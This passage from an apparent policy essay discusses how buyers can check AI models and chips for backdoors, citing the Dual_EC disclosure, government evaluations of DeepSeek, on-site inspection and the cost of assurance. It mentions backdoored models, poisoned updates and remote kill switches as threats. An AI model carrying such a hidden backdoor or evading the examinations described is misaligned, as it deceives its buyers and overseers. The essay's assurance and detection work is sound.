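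Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, set a good example in 2007 when they described a possible backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC. They showed mathematically how someone who had chosen the generator's two points could predict its output, and said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor on purpose. Any cryptographer could check the argument, and it turned out to be right. But Dual_EC stayed in commercial products until the Snowden documents appeared six years later, so a careful warning can also be too easy to ignore. Shumow and Ferguson might have achieved more if they had also plainly recommended that people stop using the generator until someone explained how the points were chosen, which would not have required any claim about intent.

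Researchers should not have to prove intent before they publish. *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, a cryptographer's blog post, points out that some innocent explanation always seems to fit a suspected backdoor. A rule requiring proof of intent would also have prevented Shumow and Ferguson from publishing.

### Who can examine a model

An examiner must have access to the evidence and no stake in the result, and few organisations have both. Competitors have the skill but profit from bad findings, and a firm that the supplier pays may want to be hired again. Governments can demand access but often take sides. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it with a warning that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Even if the tests were sound, a Chinese reader had good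 reason to discount the conclusion.

The elliptic-curve puzzle avoided this difficulty. Anthropic benefited from the publicity for Claude, but nobody had to trust the company because Valsorda could run the procedure himself. It matters much less who the examiner is when a test can be made public.

Some evidence has to stay secret, including the training data of most commercial models. In those cases, the buyer and the supplier could each appoint a specialist to work on the supplier's premises, and agree beforehand which tests to run and what result would count as a failure. This would prevent either side from changing the standard after seeing the results, as the Pentagon in effect did when it replaced its fear of a remote switch with a fear of poisoned updates. The arrangement would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense mainly for models that could do severe harm.

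### When demands for assurance do harm

Requirements like these can favour large companies. If a full examination costs $500,000, that is 0.005% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but a quarter of revenue for one with $2 million. Attestation also needs recent chips, and replicated training needs several cloud contracts. An established supplier might therefore support strict rules partly because its smaller competitors can't afford to follow them.

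Demands for openness can also penalise the developers who comply. Anyone can search the published training data of an Olmo model, find a few propaganda pages and write a headline about them. A developer that publishes nothing avoids such headlines even if its data are worse. Buyers would treat the two developers more fairly if they counted secrecy about training data as a risk in itself.

These problems are reasons to set stricter requirements where the possible loss is greater. Signatures and a list of what went into a model are cheap enough to ask of everyone. Repeated training and outside examination are worth requiring for models that control weapons, power grids or large payments, but not for a model that writes a shop's product descriptions. Where these two measures are required, governments could help small developers pay for them.

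A demand for assurance can start a rumour. When China's regulator publicly summoned Nvidia to explain the H20, it gave customers a reason to hesitate before anyone had examined a chip. A buyer can largely avoid this by asking every supplier the same questions on a fixed schedule, so that no single supplier appears to be under suspicion. The buyer should also repeat a failed test before announcing the result, in case the first was a false positive. The retest should have a short deadline, because customers remain exposed until the announcement if the fault is real.
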